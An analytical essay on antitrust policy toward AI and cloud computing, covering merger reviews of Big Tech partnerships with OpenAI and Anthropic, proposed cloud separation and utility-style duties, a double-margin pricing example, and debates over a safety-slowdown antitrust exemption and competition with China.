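In the most revealing decision, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded after 15 months that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, according to *Open and shut?* by the law firm Macfarlanes. British law recognizes several levels of influence, and moving up a level can count as a new merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but had not moved up to "de facto control". Vaithyanathan explains that the CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI had found other investors, and Microsoft had gone from being its exclusive supplier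 of computing power to having a right of first refusal. The companies were therefore able to change the facts during the inquiry.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI's reorganization left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI. Vaithyanathan argues that the dependence has only taken a new form. She is right that the two companies remain tied, but the danger has changed. Microsoft has less power to cut off OpenAI's computing supply than it had in 2023, but it still profits when OpenAI does well, which gives it a reason to compete less hard.

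Anthropic's position is different because two rival cloud providers have invested in it. As of September 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion and was Anthropic's "primary cloud provider", and Anthropic also used Amazon's chips. Alphabet had invested at least $2.25 billion. The CMA found that Amazon's partnership fell outside merger law, and in November 2024 it reached the same conclusion about Google's. Having two suppliers should make it harder for either to mistreat Anthropic. But two of the three largest cloud providers also profit when Anthropic succeeds, even though it competes with their own models.

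The European Commission began examining Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In June it concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control, so the EU Merger Regulation did not apply. SOMO and its allies complain that the EU's test misses minority stakes, and they point to Britain and Germany, where authorities can review them. But the German authority also decided that merger control did not apply to the Microsoft deal, so copying either country's rules might change little.

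Hiring a start-up's staff has proved a less reliable way around merger law. The CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger but approved it. Brazil saw the same deal as an acquisition in substance and ordered a review, using a power to call in transactions below its usual revenue thresholds. This approach is a useful model for other countries because it depends less on how the contract is structured. Brazil has not used the power to stop partnerships in general, and in 2026 it let through Microsoft's deal with Mistral and Google's with the chatbot company Character.AI.

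American law has the widest reach. In GZERO Media's *Governments sniff around Microsoft's OpenAI deal*, Mitch Stoltz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any amount of capital in a competitor if it may substantially reduce competition. The FTC could therefore challenge a minority stake without proving control. In 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over information about their AI partnerships, and it published a report in January 2025. Yet that year American enforcers challenged no prominent technology or AI deals, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). They have held back mainly as a matter of policy, which a future administration could reverse without new legislation.

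Enforcers now also learn less about deals when companies first report them. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a court struck down an expanded merger filing form because the FTC had exceeded its authority. By March 2026 companies were filing the older, shorter form again, though the agencies have asked for public comments on the process. Private plaintiffs may test the law before enforcers do. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* cites a class action that AI users brought against Microsoft in October 2025 over its deal with OpenAI.

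Meagher's allies go beyond a general call to block more AI mergers. Von Thun and Hanley would cancel exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition. SOMO's coalition wants the law to presume that an acquisition by a dominant company is harmful unless the company proves otherwise. This would help in cases like Facebook's purchase of Instagram, because the authority would no longer have to predict what a small company might have become. The presumption would not cover a partnership unless the law also counted it as an acquisition. Vaithyanathan warns that a test broad enough to cover scattered influence would also cover ordinary investments.

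Outright takeovers do face review, but the authorities often approve them. People vs Big Tech cite a finding that the Commission has blocked 0.2% of the mergers notified to it since 2005. The Commission also approved Google's purchase of the cloud security company Wiz, a decision SOMO criticized as siding with Big Tech.

### Utility-style duties

Meagher supports utility regulation in general, but the detailed plans for the cloud again come from Ramzanali and the Open Markets Institute. Both would require providers to serve similar customers on equal terms, publish their prices, and let customers move their data and combine services from different clouds. Both would also ban egress fees, the charges for moving data out.

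The Open Markets Institute and Ramzanali differ on price. The institute wants providers to show that their prices are proportionate to costs, which comes close to price control. It cites research putting the dominant providers' profit margins at 20 to 40%. Ramzanali would let providers choose their prices as long as they published them and didn't discriminate. But he would ban volume discounts and cloud credits, which would end one of the main ways providers pay for partnerships and take free computing power away from start-ups that have no partnership.

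European law already contains some of these duties. The Data Act is due to end charges for switching clouds in January 2027. The Open Markets Institute objects that the Act's ban on egress fees protects only customers who leave a provider completely, not those who want to use two clouds at once. This gap is serious for AI developers, who often need to add a second supplier more than they need to replace their current one.

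The Digital Markets Act could go further. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services, which would place special duties on them under the Act. It expected the investigation to take about a year. The Open Markets Institute thinks that even after a designation, the Act's duties would need changes to deal with cloud practices, and it asked the Commission to put stronger duties into a planned Cloud and AI Development Act. The EU's AI Act regulates the risks of AI systems but does not restrict who may own an AI developer. In Britain, the regulator was investigating Microsoft in April 2026 but backing voluntary rules for the cloud, according to Tech Policy Press.

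Authorities have moved faster on access to customers. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp's business service while it investigated. Meta had offered access for a fee, which the Commission found was "tantamount to a ban". Brazil, Italy and Türkiye also ordered Meta to suspend or change its terms, though Italy closed its case when the Commission's investigation expanded to cover it. The dispute suggests that a duty to give access has little effect without some control over price.

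Other cases against Google still concern its conduct, and none has changed what the company owns. The Commission opened a case in 2025 over Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI. In July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million for favoring its own services in search and restricting app developers, according to Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition*.

Whether such duties could replace separation depends on what one thinks is wrong with the cloud market. In the illustration above, a rule that let the rival leave cheaply would remove the provider's gain without forcing it to sell anything. SOMO's summary of its coalition's proposals takes roughly this approach. It includes gatekeeper rules for clouds and possibly foundation models, but not separation. The cloud is a weak case for another argument that may lead people to prefer duties, which is that splitting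 a natural monopoly would mean building the same infrastructure twice, because three large cloud companies already have their own data centers.

The Open Markets Institute and Ramzanali want both separation and regulation. As with Amazon's marketplace, an independent cloud company could still overcharge customers who could not leave. People vs Big Tech say a service may need to be separated before it is regulated as a utility, and they warn that such regulation can entrench a dominant company. Ramzanali's equal-access rule would still be useful if Congress rejected the separation, because it forbids a provider to favor businesses it owns, invests in or partners with.

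## Whether AI progress needs firms of this size, and other objections

Shaxson and Godfrey's claim that dominant firms exhausted their economies of scale long ago is weakest in AI. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of that, such as Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI, but few other companies could raise even a fraction of it. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Barnett estimates that ChatGPT cost several billion dollars to launch and costs billions more each year to run and improve. He also cites later estimates of about $500 million for the January 2025 chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which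 was supposedly built for a few million. The higher figure includes infrastructure and the rest of the development work.

Defenders of large firms add that one owner can plan chips, data centers and models together. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a 2026 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank skeptical of antitrust intervention, says integration can improve coordination and quality and save the cost of dealing with outside suppliers. A conglomerate can also absorb the losses if a project fails, which matters in AI because companies must order chips and electricity long before they know whether the finished model will sell. Von Thun and Hanley object to this ability to absorb losses, as with Meta's on virtual reality, but it also helps a company finance AI.

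### Three claims about size

The scale argument usually runs together three claims:

1. Leading AI needs very large computing clusters.
2. One company has to own both the cluster and the model.
3. That company also has to own a search engine, a shop or office software.

The need for large clusters is hard to dispute. An anti-monopoly column in The Nation (2025) accepts that the cloud's huge capital requirements make concentration "very likely, though not inevitable". AI Now's *Artificial Power* is more suspicious, noting that the "bigger-is-better" approach "lines up neatly with the incentives of Big Tech", which controls most of the computing power, data and talent. That is a good reason to check the claim that progress needs scale, but it doesn't refute it. Cloud companies would profit from a belief in scale whether or not it was true, and models have kept improving as developers have spent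 more on them.

AI Now makes a better argument in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, that developers' growing need for computing power favors the companies that own the cloud. If this is right, people who believe AI progress depends on scale have more reason to worry about who owns the computing clusters. Meagher does not appear to have answered the scale argument as it applies to AI, though AI Now's landscape report (2025) lists her among many other people.

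The claim that one company must own both the cluster and the model is much more doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders in AI, and neither is a cloud giant. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips under a contract, so at least some of the coordination between chips and models works across company boundaries. OpenAI has signed cloud deals with Oracle and Google and an $11.9 billion one with CoreWeave, and it has joined the Japanese investor SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan. Still, both developers have relied on the largest technology companies for computing power and capital. Their success shows that a developer doesn't need to own a cloud, but it is weaker evidence that a developer doesn't need a cloud company's money.

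Google is the best example on the other side, since it trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centers. ChatGPT had about 86% of the world's chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025 but only about 65% in January 2026, when Gemini was gaining ground. ICLE rightly cites this as evidence that leadership in AI can change quickly, but the challenger was a conglomerate that the movement wants to split. The traffic figures also don't show how much of Gemini's gain came from Google owning its chips and data centers and how much came from its search engine and phones.

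Search engines, shops and office software help AI mainly by funding it and putting it in front of customers, rather than through engineering. AI developers can also raise money elsewhere. According to Barnett's figures, investors had put about $98.7 billion into independent model developers by August 2025, though part of it came from the conglomerates. Meta reached customers by putting its assistant in WhatsApp, but still had less than 1% of the market in January 2026. This should ease fears that a conglomerate can push any AI product onto its users, but it also makes conglomerates look less necessary to AI progress.

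Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another test of whether firm size matters. The best of them trail the leading closed models by some months. Barnett thinks they threaten any developer that charges for access, and he notes that DeepSeek built its R1 model partly from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. But catching up may be much cheaper than leading. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). If the accusation is even partly right, some cheap models depend on expensive models that other companies paid to develop.

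Barnett cites Android, the open-source phone system, as a precedent for open-weight models. Nokia's rival system, Symbian, fell from 37% of the market in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014. But an open system that displaces one dominant firm can still strengthen another, in this case Google. The European Commission later found that Google had used its control of Android to protect its search engine.

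### Partnerships as a division of labor

Barnett makes the fullest case against intervening in AI partnerships. His title alludes to a film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and he likens regulators investigating such a young market to those police. He sees a partnership as an ordinary division of labor between cloud companies, which are good at supplying money and infrastructure, and small developers, which are good at inventing things. Venture capitalists may be unwilling to risk the sums a foundation model requires, and a developer without revenue can hardly sell shares to the public. He suggests that OpenAI might still be a little-known start-up without Microsoft.

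Barnett also argues that Microsoft could not lock up OpenAI's technology even if it wanted to. OpenAI licensed its chatbot to Apple in 2024, has undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers, and no longer has to offer Microsoft its cloud business first. All of this is true, but the scrutiny he objects to may have helped produce that openness.

Barnett's data cover investments by 13 large technology firms from July 2019 to December 2025. Alphabet invested in 136 AI companies, of which only two, Anthropic and AI21, made foundation models. Most of the other firms' investments were also in tools and applications, where he thinks a single company is unlikely to become dominant. He sees Microsoft's portfolio as a hedge by a company that doesn't know which part of the industry will make money.

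Barnett's totals are less impressive than they look. His figure of 648 companies counts a company once for each investor, so Anthropic, which took money from Alphabet, Amazon and Salesforce, counts three times. He credits Microsoft with about 96 companies in the text but only 25 in the table. A more serious problem is that counting companies gives a logistics start-up the same weight as OpenAI. Barnett also lists 26 funding rounds of at least $100 million that Microsoft joined. OpenAI's four rounds account for about two-thirds of the money raised in them, and Microsoft was the only investor in the largest, worth $10 billion. Microsoft seems to have made one very large investment and some small ones.

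Barnett's best point is that if authorities made partnerships difficult, independent developers might never get started, and the platforms would build the models themselves. This is a strong objection to blocking partnerships without breaking up the conglomerates. Ramzanali's draft bill avoids it in part by also barring cloud providers from building models for sale, but developers would then have to find the money elsewhere. An established developer probably could. ICLE cites a report that Anthropic was raising $10 billion in January 2026 at a $350 billion valuation. A newcomer with no product would find it much harder, and the advocates of separation have not shown who would fund one.

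Barnett's own history of computing partly supports the movement's case. Before the 1980s, he writes, manufacturers mostly sold complete systems, which left little room for specialists. The IBM PC let people combine parts from several suppliers, which made it cheaper for new companies to enter. Separating cloud from models by law would be intended to have the same effect.

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, reach a milder version of Barnett's conclusion for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. They judge the large cloud companies' influence on AI competition so far to be "on balance, positive", because it has made entry easier and they find little evidence that it has unduly constrained developers' choices. They concede that the three companies appear to win an even higher share of AI developers' business than of cloud business generally,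 and that they might close their platforms later. They also accept that regulators could act too late in AI, as regulators elsewhere in the digital economy have concluded they did. They still want intervention only against specific, well-evidenced problems.

ICLE puts more weight on the differences between AI and earlier platforms. A chatbot's user gains little from the presence of other users, so network effects are weaker and the market is less likely to tip toward one winner. Shaxson and Kilgour's argument about Facebook doesn't transfer easily to foundation models.

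The CERRE members that gave support or input to Meyers and Bourreau's project included Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators. CERRE says its members are not responsible for the contents. Barnett's author's note mentions no funder, and the text of ICLE's paper doesn't name one. None of these critics appears to address Meagher by name, but they dispute a position she shares. Barnett disagrees with AI Now and with *An Antimonopoly Approach* (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024), a law article that favors regulating AI's market structure in advance.

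### When separation raises prices

Barnett and ICLE both mention a benefit of integration that economists call removing a double margin. Suppose customers would take 100 units of an AI service if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar of its price. Each unit costs $20 to produce, all of it for computing power. A company that monopolizes both cloud and model charges $60. It sells 40 units at a margin of $40 and earns $1,600, compared with $1,599 at a price of $59 or $61.

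Suppose the single monopolist is split into a monopoly cloud and a monopoly developer. If the cloud charges the developer *w* per unit, the developer's most profitable price is halfway between *w* and 100, at which it sells (100 − *w*)/2 units. The cloud's profit is (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, which is highest when *w* is 60. The developer then charges 80 and sells only 20 units. Customers pay more than before the split, and the two companies together earn 1,200, less than the single monopolist did.

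| Cloud | Model | Price | Units sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company monopolizes both | | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Monopoly | Separate monopoly | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Competing, sold at cost | Monopoly | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Monopoly | Competing, sold at cost | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Competing, sold at cost | Competing, sold at cost | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The harm from separation thus depends on market power in both layers. If several cloud providers compete and sell at cost, the developer pays 20, charges 60 and sells 40, as the integrated monopolist did. The real cloud market falls between these cases, since its three large rivals compete but still earn healthy margins. Separation would work best alongside measures that make it easier to switch cloud providers.

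A contract can also remove the double margin. The cloud provider could sell computing power at 20 and take its profit as a fixed fee, and the developer could then charge 60. The average price would fall as the developer bought more, so the deal resembles a volume discount, which Ramzanali would ban. His bill might therefore block one of the simplest ways to remove the double margin that separation can create.

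The row with a monopoly cloud and competing models also illustrates an older defense of integration. The cloud already earns the full 1,600, so it would gain nothing by monopolizing AI as well. Barnett explains that American courts largely accepted this reasoning from the Chicago School but kept an exception for companies that use a second product to keep rivals out. In the 1990s Microsoft gave away its web browser with Windows and obstructed the distribution of Netscape's, partly because a successful browser might have weakened Windows itself. Barnett accepts that theory but denies that it fits the facts of AI. The movement's worry about the cloud is a version of the same theory. A single-period price example can't settle it, because the harm would come later, from potential rivals staying out of the market.

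### Racing and the request for an antitrust exemption

Another objection is that more rivals may race harder at the expense of safety, since a developer that stops to test a dangerous model can lose customers to one that doesn't. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, reports that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture to New York's city council in October.

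On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be acting as a cartel. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them, and AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

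The administration's "moat-digging" reply means that the companies are trying to protect themselves from challengers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had said in September, speaking for himself, that companies asking for new regulation and an exemption at the same time are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The anti-monopoly writers Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They and Ferguson may be right about the companies' motives, but a slowdown could suit the incumbents and still be necessary.

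Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 over the alleged agreement. They accept that each company may slow down alone, but argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. This is the kind of consumer welfare argument Meagher criticizes, because it is based on subscribers' losses and leaves out any danger to everyone else. Her framework makes a slowdown easier to justify, but gives little support for letting the largest companies arrange one in private. Her proposal to bring cartel cases only against dominant firms would still allow cases against these companies if they counted as dominant.

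AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller, a practicing lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows much joint safety work. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an exemption is necessary.

The EU's antitrust chief says that competition in AI reduces risk, judging by the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, while others fear a race. The two sides may have different risks in mind. Competition plausibly reduces dependence on a single supplier, and the column in The Nation warns that concentration in cloud computing makes widespread system failure more likely. But competition does much less to stop a developer from cutting corners to get ahead.

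The racing objection is weaker against breakups than it first appears. A handful of very large or well-funded companies are already racing, so today's level of concentration hasn't prevented a race. Selling Azure would give a cloud a new owner but wouldn't add any model developers. The objection is stronger against utility-style duties, which are meant to help new developers enter. More developers would make a voluntary slowdown harder to arrange, and a cloud that had to serve every customer on equal terms couldn't turn away a reckless one unless the law made an exception for safety.

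### Competition with China

President Trump played down the need for checks on AI in September 2026 because he feared losing America's edge over China, as ABC7 New York's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. He was talking about regulation in general, but the same concern applies to breakups. If the best Chinese models are only months behind, American companies could lose their lead during a reorganization that distracted them for a year or two. Ramzanali's draft increases that risk by allowing twelve months for separation, because a rushed separation is more likely to go wrong.

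Narechania and Sitaraman reply that an unregulated AI oligopoly itself damages national security. A breakup would also leave the country with the same data centers, chips and engineers under different owners. And if the American agencies are right about distillation, the country is losing part of its lead through the models' outputs, and a company's size does not prevent this.

In Europe, the argument from national strength often favors intervention because the dominant companies are foreign. European AI & Society Fund's *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back* calls for breaking the hold of American technology companies to make room for other infrastructure. Meyers and Bourreau would rather help European developers by keeping competition effective and giving challengers fair commercial opportunities. A European authority would also find a breakup harder to carry out because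 the companies' headquarters and much of their infrastructure are outside its territory.
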